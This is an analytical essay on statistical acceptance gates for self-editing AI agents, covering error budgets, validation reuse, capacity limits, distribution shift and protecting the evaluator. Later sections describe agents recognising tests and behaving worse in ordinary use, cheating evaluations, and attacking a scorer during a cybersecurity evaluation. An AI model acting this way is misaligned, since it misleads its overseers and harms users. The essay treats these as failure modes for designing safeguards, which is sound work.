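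The language model's contribution is uncertain. The final score averaged 44.9% with its multipliers and 43.8% with the multiplier fixed at 1, a difference smaller than either standard error. More than half of that difference came from a single run. In round 2 of that run, the proposer suggested an edit that broke complex questions into parts but kept the instruction to pick the first title. The language model recommended a very conservative allocation, and TRUST rejected the edit, while the version with the fixed multiplier accepted it. The edit would have helped a little, but TRUST later found a better one and finished at 47.2%, compared with 43.9% for the fixed version.

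### The dispute over the right criterion

In the first version of *SGM*, Wu and colleagues also used their argument about lasting damage to reject false-discovery control, which they said regulates only temporary errors. Gao and colleagues reply that familywise control is so conservative that the gate rejects useful edits. They cite the SGM baselines, which accepted three edits in 60 runs.

Those baselines are weak evidence about the criterion. With 40 problems and the experiment's error schedule, the Hoeffding gate required a lead of 32 points in the first round and 52 in the last, and the empirical Bernstein bound is even stricter in samples this small. A fair comparison would give a familywise gate the same e-process and tolerance as TRUST. If that gate divided a budget of 0.30 equally over 30 rounds, it would test every candidate at 0.01, which is also TRUST's level for an ordinary candidate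 until the first acceptance. The two gates would differ only after that, and none of the baselines measures by how much. The ablation suggests that much of TRUST's advantage comes from its tolerance, which a familywise gate could also use.

A simulation in the revised *SGM* paper isolates the effect of strictness better, although it compares the familywise gate with a 5% limit per test and not with TRUST. When the best available edits gained 25 points, the familywise gate accepted 5.0 useful edits per run and the per-test gate accepted 5.4. When the best edits gained only 10 points, the gates accepted 0.3 and 1.3. Gao and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest when improvements are small. Most of the errors that the familywise gate prevented in the simulation were mild. In the setting with large gains, 4% of the per-test gate's runs accepted at least one edit that was no better, but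 only 0.05% accepted a harmful one.

The argument about lasting damage also has a gap, because good edits last too. Suppose an agent accepts 18 edits that each gain 2 points and two that each lose 1 point, and the effects add up. It ends 34 points ahead. A stricter gate that accepted only six of the good edits and neither bad one would leave it 12 points ahead. When losses are small and later gains can offset them, it makes little sense to give up most of the improvement to avoid every mistake. But the false evolution rate doesn't reflect how much each edit gains or loses. If 19 edits each gain 0.1 points and one loses 12, the share of false edits is 5% and the agent is about 10 points worse off. A low share implies progress only if something else limits the size of the losses.

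The looser criterion is easier to accept if the designers retest accepted edits on fresh problems and can restore old versions. But confirming a 1-point loss may take tens of thousands of problems, and by then later edits may depend on the faulty one.

Wu and colleagues' argument is most convincing for severe harm. Suppose one of 20 accepted edits stops an agent from asking before it deletes a user's files. The other 19 edits don't make up for the lost files, yet a false evolution rate of 5% allows one such edit in every run. A familywise limit of 5% allows it in at most one run in 20, provided that the test measures deletions. Accepting more harmless edits lowers the share of bad ones but doesn't make the deletion less damaging.

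Designers could limit the share of accepted edits that reduce accuracy, and set a separate familywise limit on the chance of accepting even one edit that weakens a safeguard. A change to a prompt can affect both accuracy and safeguards, so every candidate edit would have to pass both tests.

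## Reusing the same validation data

Limits on the familywise error rate or the false evolution rate over a whole run require each test to be valid regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Testing an agent on the same 40 problems every round can break this requirement, even if its designers do the statistics correctly, because the results of one round affect the candidates in the next.

### How a proposer fits its edits to the test

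Suppose the proposer sees which problems the incumbent failed and adds the solutions to five of them to the prompt. The candidate wins those five problems and loses none, so it passes the exact test at the 5% level with a p-value of 3.1%, although it may be no better on any other problem. The p-value is the chance that a useless edit would do this well if the proposer had written it without knowing the problems, but this proposer knew them.

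Total scores alone can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent answers 40 yes-or-no questions using each of 40 random rules and sees only the total score for each rule. It then reverses every rule that scored below half and lets all 40 rules vote on each question. The vote will be right on about 79% of those 40 questions, but on only 50% of new ones. Keeping only the best rule would give a score of about 67% on the original questions.

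With k rules and n questions, the expected score of the vote is approximately

Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score depends only on the ratio k/n, so a set of 400 questions becomes equally misleading after 400 scored rules. Few proposers would do this on purpose. But one that keeps the changes that raised the score and reverses those that lowered it is doing something similar.

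### The reusable holdout

The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. One of its best-known remedies, from *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *Science*, 2015), is to keep the validation set hidden and limit what each answer reveals about it. A counting argument shows why this helps.

Suppose the gate tells the proposer only whether it accepted each candidate, and the run ends at the third acceptance or after 40 rounds. Each candidate then depends only on the pattern of earlier acceptances. (If the proposer uses random numbers, imagine drawing them all in advance.) The number of possible combinations of a round and an earlier pattern is

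C(40, 1) + C(40, 2) + C(40, 3) = 10,700.

In principle, the designers could list all 10,700 pairs of candidate and incumbent before drawing the validation set, so that none could be fitted to it. By the union bound, testing each pair at level 0.05/10,700 keeps the chance of any false acceptance at or below 5%.

A candidate with no losses then needs 18 wins, compared with 10 if each of the 40 attempts had fresh data and an equal share of the budget. With 1,000 rounds, it needs 32 wins on reused data and 15 on fresh data. The evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the number of rounds a set can support grows exponentially with its size. This holds only while acceptances are rare. If any number of the 40 rounds could end in acceptance, there would be about a trillion possible patterns of acceptance and rejection, and a candidate would need 45 wins without a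 loss, more than a set of 40 problems can supply.

A proposer that needs scores can get them in a similar way. It develops its edits on separate problems, and a program compares each score there with the score on the hidden set. If the two differ by no more than a fixed amount, the program returns only "consistent". Otherwise it reveals the hidden score, rounded to a whole percentage point. The designers replace the hidden set after ten such disclosures. For 1,000 queries, about 20,000 hidden problems are enough to keep every hidden score within 5 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. A million queries would need about 34,000. Using a fresh set for each query would require more than two million problems in total for 1,000 queries.

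### Fresh problems for every decision

The simplest remedy is to use fresh problems for each attempt, which leaves the proposer free to study every past result. But this requires many problems. If a 5% budget is split equally among 40 attempts, the agent needs about 280 problems per attempt, or 11,000 in total, to detect a ten-point gain with 80% power. Rejected candidates use up problems too, although the proposer can study those problems afterwards.

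Based on the counting argument, the designers could use fewer problems by replacing the validation set only after the gate accepts a candidate. As long as the gate keeps rejecting and reveals nothing else, the proposer follows a single path of candidates that was fixed before the designers drew the set. Dividing the error budget in the ordinary way is then enough. A run with three acceptances would need at most four sets, or about 1,100 problems. However, the proposer has to learn from failures on other problems, because revealing even one list of failed validation problems would invalidate the argument.

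### Fresh draws from a fixed pool

Wu and colleagues prove a more limited guarantee that holds even if the proposer knows every problem in the pool. The gate fixes the candidate, the incumbent, the test level and the number of draws before it draws problems at random from the pool, with replacement.

If scoring is deterministic, each of the m problems in the pool has a fixed difference d between the two versions' scores, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Each new draw is equally likely to pick any problem, so its expected difference is

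(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m,

which is the candidate's average gain on the pool. The proposer can design an edit to change these differences, but it can't predict which problems the gate will draw. A test on the new draws is therefore valid for the average gain on the pool, however well the proposer knows the problems.

The gate must draw new samples each time. If it draws a problem again, it may look up the stored answer, but it may not count an old sample a second time. The argument also fails if the proposer chooses the candidate after seeing the current samples, or if the agent's performance affects which problems stay in the pool.

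This guarantee does not extend to new tasks. Suppose an agent stores the answers to all 200 problems in its pool. Its accuracy on the pool rises from 60% to 100%, and the gate correctly certifies a gain, but the agent may be no better at anything its users ask. Wu and colleagues state this limit, which also applies to their image classifier. The 3,941 wins that led the gate to accept its first candidate are evidence only about a fixed pool of images. With only 200 problems, designers could run both versions on the whole pool and calculate the average gain exactly, without a statistical test. Random draws mainly save computation when the pool is large.

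### TRUST's allowance for reuse

TRUST, by Gao and colleagues, targets new tasks but reuses problems, and it requires stronger evidence to compensate. Each round draws up to 40 problems without replacement from a pool of 200, then returns them. Before each draw, the gate calculates ζ, the probability that the next problem was used in an earlier round. ζ equals the share of the problems still available in the current round that earlier rounds have used.

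TRUST's e-process rescales each score difference to a value Y between 0 and 1. Without reuse, its average is at most p = (1 − ε)/2 for a candidate that loses at least the tolerance ε. Gao and colleagues assume that reuse raises this limit by at most β on a problem the agent has faced before. The limit for the next draw is then a weighted average over unused and reused problems:

u = (1 − ζ) × p + ζ × (p + β) = p + ζβ.

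The gate then uses u in place of p, so each result multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × (Y − u)/u, where λ is the stake.

With the paper's settings, ε is 0.10 and β is 0.01, so p is 0.45. Suppose the first round used 40 problems. At the first draw of round 2, ζ is 40/200 = 0.2, and u is 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.452. With a stake of 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.548/0.452 = 1.606. The table compares this with draws from an unused pool and a fully used one.

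| Share already used (ζ) | Limit (u) | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | × 1.611 | × 1.056 | × 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.452 | × 1.606 | × 1.053 | × 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.460 | × 1.587 | × 1.043 | × 0.5 |

These differences are small for one problem but add up over a round. Forty ties bring the wealth to 8.7 with an unused pool and to 5.5 with a used one. The experiments run for 30 rounds, and if every round uses its full 40 problems, an average of 89% of the pool has been used after the first ten.

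The false-evolution theorem holds only if β is large enough. Because Y halves every difference, a β of 0.01 corresponds to 2 points of accuracy. The theorem therefore covers a candidate that truly loses 10 points only if it appears to lose at least 8 on reused problems. A proposer that writes the solutions to failed problems into the agent's memory could easily make the loss look smaller than that. If reuse makes a 10-point loss look like a 2-point gain, then with a stake of 0.5 and 40 used problems, the proof guarantees only that the chance of accepting the candidate is at most about eight times the test level.

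The correction also treats all reuse alike, so a problem whose full solution the proposer has read counts the same as one that only contributed to an average score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of feedback can produce different amounts of bias, but they offer no way to estimate β from data. Only β = 0.55 needs no assumption. But with that value, u equals 1 once the agent has used the whole pool, so even a win adds nothing and the gate can't accept any more edits.

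Without the correction, 23% of accepted edits in the HotpotQA ablation failed to improve the test score, compared with 10% at a β of 0.01 and none at 0.03. The average gain was 11.0 points without the correction, 11.6 with a β of 0.01, and lower at larger values. With five runs per setting, the 0.6-point difference is well within the noise. The results suggest that some correction is useful, but they don't show that a β of 0.01 is enough to satisfy the theorem's assumption.

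*PACE* uses the same 40 problems in every round but makes no correction for this reuse. ZayxShawn relied instead on the audits with unused problems. Those audits can catch overfitting that has already happened, but each run had at most about one accepted edit, so they provide little evidence about a long run in which many edits are accepted using the same problems.

### Limiting the agent's capacity

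Designers can also make reuse safe by restricting which versions the agent can ever adopt. If one error bound holds for all of them, it doesn't matter how the proposer found the one it submits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) use this idea to study when an agent that rewrites itself can still learn reliably, in the preprint *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

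The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of predictors. For yes-or-no predictions, it is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family contains a predictor for every possible combination of answers. For example, one family contains a rule for each number k, which answers yes if the input is at least k. For a single input such as 5, some rules answer yes and others answer no. But for any two different numbers, such as 5 and 8, no rule answers yes to the smaller and no to the larger. This family has a VC dimension of 1, even though it contains infinitely many rules.

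A family is distribution-free learnable if some fixed number of training examples is enough to reach a chosen accuracy with a chosen confidence, whatever distribution the examples come from. Let the reachable family contain every predictor available to the agent after any sequence of edits that its own acceptance rule allows. The theorem is that

the reachable family is distribution-free learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

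Suppose first that the VC dimension is at most K. A standard result in learning theory then limits the gap between measured and true error for every member of the family *at once*. With n examples and probability at least 1 − δ, no gap is larger than a constant times

√( (K + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The bound covers the agent's final predictor, whatever edits the agent made, because that predictor belongs to the family. If the agent picks the predictor with the lowest training error among those its final design allows, its true error exceeds the lowest true error possible under that design by at most twice the bound on the gap between training and true error.

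Now suppose the VC dimension is infinite. For any number m of training examples, there are 2m inputs that reachable predictors can label in every possible way. If coin tosses decide the correct labels and the examples are drawn uniformly at random from these inputs, the agent sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the labels of the rest. On average, it will be wrong on at least a quarter of all 2m inputs. Because this holds for every m, no fixed number of examples is enough.

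The first version of the paper limited the capacity of each design separately, which doesn't by itself limit the capacity of all reachable predictors together. Suppose each design contains a single predictor, a fixed lookup table. Each design has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch to any table can fit any set of labels. The later version measures the capacity of the combined family and notes this problem.

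Wang and colleagues also show how an agent could lose learnability by following its own goals. Suppose its utility never falls when the training fit improves, and includes a bonus for greater capacity. If there is always an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit, the agent will accept such edits forever. The bonus makes this almost inevitable, but few designers would include one. Without it, the agent can still lose learnability if its rule for accepting edits allows capacity to grow, but nothing forces it to.

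### A validation margin and a capacity cap

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that combines two requirements. The designers first fix a family with a VC dimension of at most K, and calculate a bound e on the gap between validation error and true error for all its members. The gate accepts a candidate only if it belongs to the family and

validation error of candidate ≤ validation error of incumbent − (2e + τ),

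where τ is the smallest improvement worth making. The incumbent must also belong to the family. The true error of the candidate is then at most its validation error plus e, which is at most the incumbent's validation error minus e and τ, which is at most the incumbent's *true* error minus τ. Every accepted edit therefore lowers the true error by at least τ.

With this gate, the agent can test any number of edits on one validation set without increasing the total chance of error. The gate needs no schedule of shrinking test levels, because e already allows for every candidate the proposer could submit. The designers must set the family, e and τ without looking at the validation set. The gate also limits how many edits the agent can accept. If τ is 1 point, an agent that starts with a 40% error rate can accept at most 40 edits.

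Wang and colleagues call this rule "Two-Gate". Cai and colleagues use the same name for a different rule, which checks the gain on failed tasks and the change on solved ones but does not limit capacity.

The first version of the paper compares the gate with "destructive" policies that keep expanding the family of predictors. The gate accepted a few early edits and then stopped. Its final test loss was 0.350, compared with 0.409 for the destructive policy. In another experiment, the family stayed fixed and the agent could only change how it trained. The gate stopped training once the total size of the update steps reached a preset budget, which kept the difference between test and training loss small. The destructive policy kept training and ended with a larger difference. These results illustrate overfitting, but they don't isolate the benefit of the capacity cap, because the gated agent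 also had to show an improvement on validation data.

### Computing a cap for a language model

The first version suggests tracking simple proxies for capacity, such as the number of parameters in a network, documents in a retrieval system or functions in an agent's tool library. The cap would grow with the square root of the amount of training data. A proxy supports the guarantee only if it limits the VC dimension of the combined family. Wang and colleagues describe finding such a proxy as an open problem for agents that edit several parts of themselves.

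For edits to a prompt of limited length, a crude cap is easy to compute, because the number of possible prompts is finite. If the agent can reach N versions, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

e = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

The table shows how many validation problems it takes to bring e down to 5 points with 95% confidence. It assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and weights stored in 16 bits each.

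| What the agent may change | Possible versions | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens of its prompt | 50,000^10 | 22,000 |
| 100 tokens of its prompt | 50,000^100 | 217,000 |
| All weights of a one-billion-parameter model | 2^(16 billion) | 2.2 trillion |

Even if e is only 5 points, a candidate must lead by at least 10 points on validation to pass. The cap can be computed for short prompts, but it is very demanding, and it is useless for weights.

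Large neural networks often perform well on new data although their capacity far exceeds what such bounds allow. The theorem is consistent with this because it concerns a guarantee for every possible distribution, and an agent may learn its actual tasks well without one. Wang and colleagues reply that a single oversized model may generalise, but that an agent which expands its capacity over hundreds of edits accumulates risk. That is plausible, but neither the theorem nor their small experiments show how fast the risk would grow in a language model.

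Restricting feedback takes far fewer validation problems than restricting the edits. If the proposer learns only whether each edit was accepted, and the run ends at the third acceptance or after 40 rounds, N is about 10,700, however long the prompts are. By the same formula, about 2,600 problems are then enough, instead of 217,000.

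## When an edit changes the conditions of its own evaluation

A test on fresh problems is valid only for the kind of tasks the problems came from and the score the gate used. Once the edited system is in use, the tasks can change over time, the edit can change which tasks the system receives, or the score can stop measuring what the designers care about. Stricter test levels don't solve any of these problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget can't make up for a badly chosen objective or an evaluator that has changed.

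### Tasks that change over time

Suppose the mathematics agent adopts an edit in June, and in September its users start a new school year with different topics. The more the mix of tasks has changed, the more of the certified gain could disappear. Total variation distance measures this change as the largest change in the share of any group of tasks. If geometry rises from 10% to 11.5% of requests and all other topics shrink in proportion, the distance is 0.015.

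When scores lie between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.015 can change one version's average score by at most 0.015. The gain is the difference between two versions' averages, so it can change by up to 0.03 if one average falls while the other rises. For example, suppose the candidate alone solves 3% of the test problems and the versions agree on the rest, so the gain is 0.03. If 1.5% of requests then move from problems that only the candidate solves to problems that only the incumbent solves, each version alone solves 1.5% of requests, and the gain is zero.

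This is the worst case. Most changes in the tasks will affect both versions in much the same way, and some will increase the gain, but a guarantee must allow for the worst case unless the designers know more about the change.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound for a whole run that deducts these shifts:

final score − initial score ≥ (sum of guaranteed gains from accepted edits) − (sum of shifts between rounds).

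Each score measures performance on the tasks current at the time. The bound subtracts each shift in the tasks only once, because every test uses the current round's tasks and only the version in use carries over to the next round's. It subtracts the shift even in rounds where the gate accepts no edit. Suppose a run has 40 rounds and the gate accepts ten edits, each with a guaranteed gain of 0.01, for a total of 0.10. If the tasks shift by 0.003 per round, the deductions total 0.12. The agent could then finish 0.02 below its starting score, even though every edit was an improvement when the gate accepted it.

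The deduction is larger if the test problems differ from the requests users are sending at the time. For a single round, Cai and colleagues show that

expected change in use ≥ G − 2b − s − 2m.

G is the expected guaranteed gain, counting the gain as zero when the gate accepts nothing, b is the probability of a wrong acceptance, s is the shift to the next round, and m is the mismatch between test problems and actual requests. A mismatch of 0.015 is enough to cancel a G of 0.03.

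To use these bounds, designers have to estimate the shifts. Cai and colleagues propose sorting tasks into categories fixed in advance and comparing each category's share of requests over time. This works only if a version scores about the same on every task within a category. If geometry problems become harder but stay at 10% of requests, the comparison will miss the shift. Dividing the run into periods with separate error budgets doesn't help either because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a change in the tasks calls for a new argument that the test is valid.

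### Learning how readily to approve updates

A version that nobody edits can get worse when the tasks change, but the gates described so far treat keeping the incumbent as the safe choice. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem for medical software. The earlier policies of Feng, Emerson and Simon control errors only if the patient distribution stays the same.

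The new method, called learning-to-approve, lets the software decline to make a prediction at a fixed cost c. A hospital could then ask a physician or order another test. The method repeats these steps:

1. The developer proposes a new model, which joins the pool of earlier ones.
2. Several approval strategies each assign weights to the models and to the option of declining.
3. The method averages these weights, giving more influence to strategies with a better record, and uses the result for one period.
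4. It collects a batch of patients with known outcomes and updates each strategy's influence.

The update multiplies each strategy's influence by e^(−λ × loss), where loss is the strategy's average loss in the latest batch, then rescales the influences to sum to 1. In Feng's simulations, λ averaged 1.6. At that value, if one strategy has a loss of 0.1 and another 0.3 in every period, the ratio of the first's influence to the second's grows by a factor of 1.38 each period and about 25 over ten periods.

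The strategies range from approving every new model at once to always declining. One uses repeated t-tests, which suit a stable population. Another, MarkovHedge, comes from research on prediction when an adversary controls the data. The method also computes an upper confidence bound on each model's loss and excludes the model if that bound exceeds the loss assigned to declining by more than a set margin.

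Feng shows how to choose the settings so that the expected loss, averaged over the run, is at most c + ε, where ε is a margin the designers set. The proof assumes a known limit on how much any model's average loss can rise from recent periods to the next. Within that limit, the population may change in response to the approvals. In the simulations, ε was 60% of c, so the guarantee allowed an average loss of up to 1.6 times the loss from always declining.

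Those simulations ran for 50 periods with 75 patients in each. Repeated t-tests did well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted with each model approval. MarkovHedge showed the opposite pattern. A version of learning-to-approve with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best fixed strategy in all four settings.

Feng also tried the method on intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019, to predict which patients would die in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every quarterly update without a test gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while learning-to-approve and repeated t-tests averaged about 0.08. The updates in this dataset were mostly good, so the more cautious methods did only slightly worse. On a second task, predicting ratings from Yelp reviews, a locked model's loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated t-tests did best,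 and learning-to-approve came close.

A self-editing agent could use this method only if someone graded a representative sample of its work in every period. This is feasible for school mathematics but much harder for long software projects, where it may take months to find out whether the work was good. The guarantee also covers only the average of a single measure, so several good months can offset a very bad one.

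### Edits that change the tasks

Suppose an edit makes the agent's explanations shorter without affecting its accuracy on last month's problems. Students who need detailed explanations stop using it, and those who stay send harder problems. The agent's accuracy falls, and no test on last month's problems could have predicted this.

Researchers use the term performative prediction for systems that influence the data they are later judged on. A central result, by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, concerns a system that repeatedly retrains on the data its latest version has produced. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies it to agents. The result starts from a limit on how strongly the data respond:

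distance between the two data distributions ≤ ε × distance between the two versions.

The distance between the data distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then settles down, with the remaining distance shrinking by at least a constant factor each time, if

ε < γ/β.

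γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. Mathematicians call this shrinking a contraction.

For example, a hospital might predict how many patients will visit its emergency department each day and hire staff to match. More staff means shorter waits, which attract more patients. Suppose the number of visits is 50 + ε × prediction, and the hospital uses squared error as its loss, for which γ/β is 1. If ε is 0.5, a prediction of 60 leads to 80 visits. If the hospital then uses each result as its next prediction, it gets 90 visits, then 95, approaching 100. If ε is 1.5, the same starting prediction leads to 140 visits, then 260, then 440.

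If retraining is a contraction, it converges, but not necessarily to a better system. The final version is the best one for the data it produces, but even the best version may do poorly on that data.

The condition is also hard to apply to prompt edits. It requires a loss function with a minimum curvature and a meaningful distance between versions, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts. Sengupta counts any change to the harness as one unit of distance and warns that the condition may fail for large language models.

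Cai and colleagues avoid these requirements by asking for a limit on how far the tasks would shift if the system adopted the candidate. They deduct this limit once, because only the candidate has to face new tasks. In the earlier example of their rule, the estimated contribution from failed tasks had to exceed about 0.031. If the edit could shift the tasks by up to 0.05, the threshold rises to about 0.081. The designers need this limit before they adopt the edit, because the requests that show how users responded arrive too late to justify the decision.

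### SEA's gate

Sengupta's system, SEA, has a gate that is meant to account for both kinds of change. SEA keeps the language model fixed and lets the agent edit its harness. For instance, a coding agent can change how many steps it may take, or how long it may read code before it must start editing.

The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes a lower bound on the average gain that remains valid however often the gate checks it, and then corrects this bound:

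corrected bound = lower bound on gain − ε × W.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the two versions' scores. By default, ε is 0.1, and the gate accepts the candidate if the corrected bound is at least −0.02. This tolerance allows bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive accepted edits.

The correction misses much of what it is meant to cover. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so W can't show which tasks the candidate would attract. When every answer is right or wrong, W is the difference in accuracy, and the gate deducts a tenth of it. The correction therefore takes one point from a candidate that scores ten points higher, but nothing from the edit that shortens explanations, because accuracy on the old problems is unchanged.

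A trend test checks for changes over time by fitting a line to the incumbent's average scores from past rounds. It then randomly flips the signs of the scores' deviations from a flat line to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a slope. The gate normally subtracts a radius from the measured gain to get a lower bound. If the trend is unlikely to be chance, the gate subtracts the radius again. Good edits can also produce a trend, because the incumbent's scores rise after the gate accepts one.

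Subtracting the radius twice makes a very cautious gate even stricter. With SEA's default 5% error budget, Sengupta's formula gives a radius of at least 0.54 for the first candidate on 40 tasks. If the trend test finds a change, the total deduction is 1.09, which is more than the largest possible gain, so the gate can't accept anything. For right-or-wrong answers, a candidate with a measured gain of ten points would need about 1,000 tasks to pass if the test finds no change and 3,900 if it finds one.

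Like a Seldonian algorithm, SEA's gate keeps the incumbent when the bound is too low, and Sengupta says it may abstain in this way indefinitely. In Feng's method, the software abstains by declining to make a prediction, which limits the harm from an outdated model. SEA's gate abstains only from the edit, so an outdated incumbent stays in use.

Sengupta does not prove that the combined procedure is safe. Each statistical component has a published justification, but the proofs assume that the tasks, the data and the evaluator don't depend on the system being tested. The designers must also choose ε themselves, because no method for estimating it during a run has its own guarantee. The trend correction comes from work on changes with outside causes, so Sengupta considers it only a heuristic for changes the agent itself causes.

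SEA's main experiments don't test the gate. Sengupta switched it off, even in the full system, because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else combined. On 52 software repair tasks, the full system without the gate solved 34 with the model GPT-5.5, while a control with the same scaffolding but no active algorithms solved 29. With GLM 5.2, the figures were 28 and 24.

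In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the same configuration as the control. It still solved 36 tasks, compared with the control's 29. Sengupta attributes this to luck. If so, chance alone produced a seven-task difference, larger than the five-task gain reported for the full system from one run of each configuration.

### Scores that stop measuring what they should

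A gate can also certify the wrong thing even when the tasks look right and the statistics are sound. This happens if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test, or if it interferes with the scoring.

Suppose the agent always asks for permission before deleting files in a test, but in ordinary use it deletes files without asking in one task out of 1,000. After 30,000 test tasks without a violation, the gate's 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is below one in 10,000, but the true rate in ordinary use is ten times higher. More test tasks would lower the bound and move it further from the true rate.

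A guarantee based on test tasks can fail even if the system can barely tell them from real ones. The worst-case deduction from a measured gain is twice the total variation distance between test and real tasks, so a distance of 0.015 is enough to cancel a gain of 0.03. If the system sees an equal mix of both, its best possible accuracy at telling them apart is (1 + distance)/2, which is 50.75% at that distance, barely better than guessing. If it can tell them apart 75% of the time, the distance is at least 0.5 and the deduction cancels any possible gain. This ability does no harm if the system behaves the same way on both kinds of task, but you can't tell from the score whether it does.

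Cheating can affect a measurement far more than sampling noise does. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. A confidence interval calculated under either scoring rule would not reflect this 24-fold difference.

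An agent may also target the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded in an August report that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

To avoid fitting its repairs to the official tests, SEA uses them only once, to grade the final result. It guides the search for a repair with tests that the model writes from the description of a software bug, keeping only those that fail on the unrepaired code. A wrong repair can still pass these tests. If a gate used them to judge edits to the harness, an edit that led the model to write easier tests could look like an improvement.

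### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Wu and colleagues require a protected verification layer that candidate edits cannot change or bypass. This layer contains the evaluator, the code for the statistical test and the record of the error budget, and it controls access to the confirmation data. Their guarantee assumes that the layer works correctly.

The evaluator, the confirmation data and the budget record all need protection. An edit that made the evaluator more lenient would help later candidates pass without improving them. An edit that gave the proposer access to the confirmation data would let the proposer fit candidates to that data. The budget record determines the level of the next test. Under the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], an edit that reset the count after 39 attempts would make that level about 800 times higher.

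The gate can't approve changes to its own evaluator in the usual way. If the agent proposes a new scoring program, results from the old program show only how the agent performs by the old standard, and relying on the new one would mean trusting it before anyone had checked it. Wu and colleagues therefore require a separate argument that the new evaluator is valid, along with consistent accounting for the risk already taken. To support the validity argument, people could, for example, compare both programs' scores with grades they had assigned by hand.

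This restriction limits what "recursive" self-modification can mean. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite even its own proof searcher, but Wu and colleagues exclude "unrestricted rewriting of its own verifier". Their system can improve its model, training procedure and task code, then use the result to develop further edits. It could also edit its proposer, because the error guarantee holds for any proposer that can't reach the protected layer. But the standard for accepting edits stays fixed unless someone outside the loop changes it.

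A ban on edits doesn't protect the evaluator if the agent can reach it through ordinary actions. The July attack happened while the agents were working on their assigned tasks, and no gate had approved an edit to the scorer. The protection therefore has to cover everything the agent can do during a test. The statistical theorem assumes that this computer security is already in place. Even a tamper-proof evaluator gives misleading scores if the agent recognises the test.

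### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring works best for tasks that change over time, provided someone grades a representative sample of recent work. A test at the 5% level needs about 1,700 graded requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 57%. At 100 a week, that takes four months. SEA's trend test can't replace this monitoring because it uses only scores on the gate's own tasks, so it can't detect a change in users' requests if those tasks stay the same.

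Changes caused by an edit are harder to identify because other things change at the same time. If accuracy drops in September, the cause could be the new explanations or the new school year. Designers can separate the two by leaving a random group of users on the old version and grading both groups' requests. This comparison reveals the effect only after some users have received the edit, and it can miss effects that spread between the groups, such as students recommending the agent to each other.

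People can often detect interference with the scoring by regrading a random sample of answers on a system the agent can't reach. Large differences between the two sets of grades would mean something is wrong, but the cause could be tampering or an ordinary bug.

An agent that recognises tests can score as well as one that always behaves well, so designers need to compare its test scores with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the agent deletes files without permission in one out of 1,000 ordinary tasks, reviewers who check 3,000 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. They should choose the tasks at random after the agent has finished, so that it can't tell which ones they will review. The review still won't expose a flaw in the gate's criterion if the reviewers use the same criterion.

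## Carrying out an accepted edit and checking the record

The way someone runs a gate can break its guarantee, even if the gate has a good criterion, valid data and a protected evaluator. A crash during a test can do this, and so can a small repair just before installation. The designers therefore need a fixed procedure for each attempt, and a record that lets other people check whether it was followed.

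### The procedure

1. The agent screens proposals on development data, where it can run as many comparisons as it likes. This keeps hopeless edits from using up the error budget. If the agent screens on confirmation data instead, it fits the candidate to the test. The access log will then show that it read those problems before the attempt began, and certified gains will tend to shrink on new problems.
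2. The gate freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring program and the test, including the number of problems. It stores a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. This stops anyone from adjusting the score or the sample size to suit the results. Warning signs include a file with a later date than the first result, and sample sizes that vary between attempts for no stated reason.
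3. The gate reserves the test level by recording it, with the attempt's number, before it sees any confirmation results. Otherwise it could charge only the successful attempts to the budget. A record with this fault shows no deductions for rejected edits.
4. The gate collects the evidence as planned. If a fixed-sample test ended early, just after the candidate pulled ahead, someone was probably peeking. Crashes can also bias the result. A candidate that crashes on hard problems will look better than it is if the gate drops those problems, so the gate should count each crash as a wrong answer. Dropped problems leave fewer scores in the record than draws.
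5. The system installs exactly the version the gate tested, or keeps the old one. Engineers may want to fix a small bug first, compress the weights to save money, or retrain the model with the confirmation data included. Each of these produces a version that nobody has tested, and its hash won't match the one in the record.
6. The gate records the outcome, even if the attempt failed or stopped halfway. An interrupted attempt keeps its number and its level. The gate can finish it under the same plan or count it as a rejection, but can't start it afresh, because people could then abort every test that was going badly. Missing attempt numbers suggest that someone did.

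Steps 2 and 3 meet the trajectory theorem's requirement that the gate fix the level and both versions before it receives any data.

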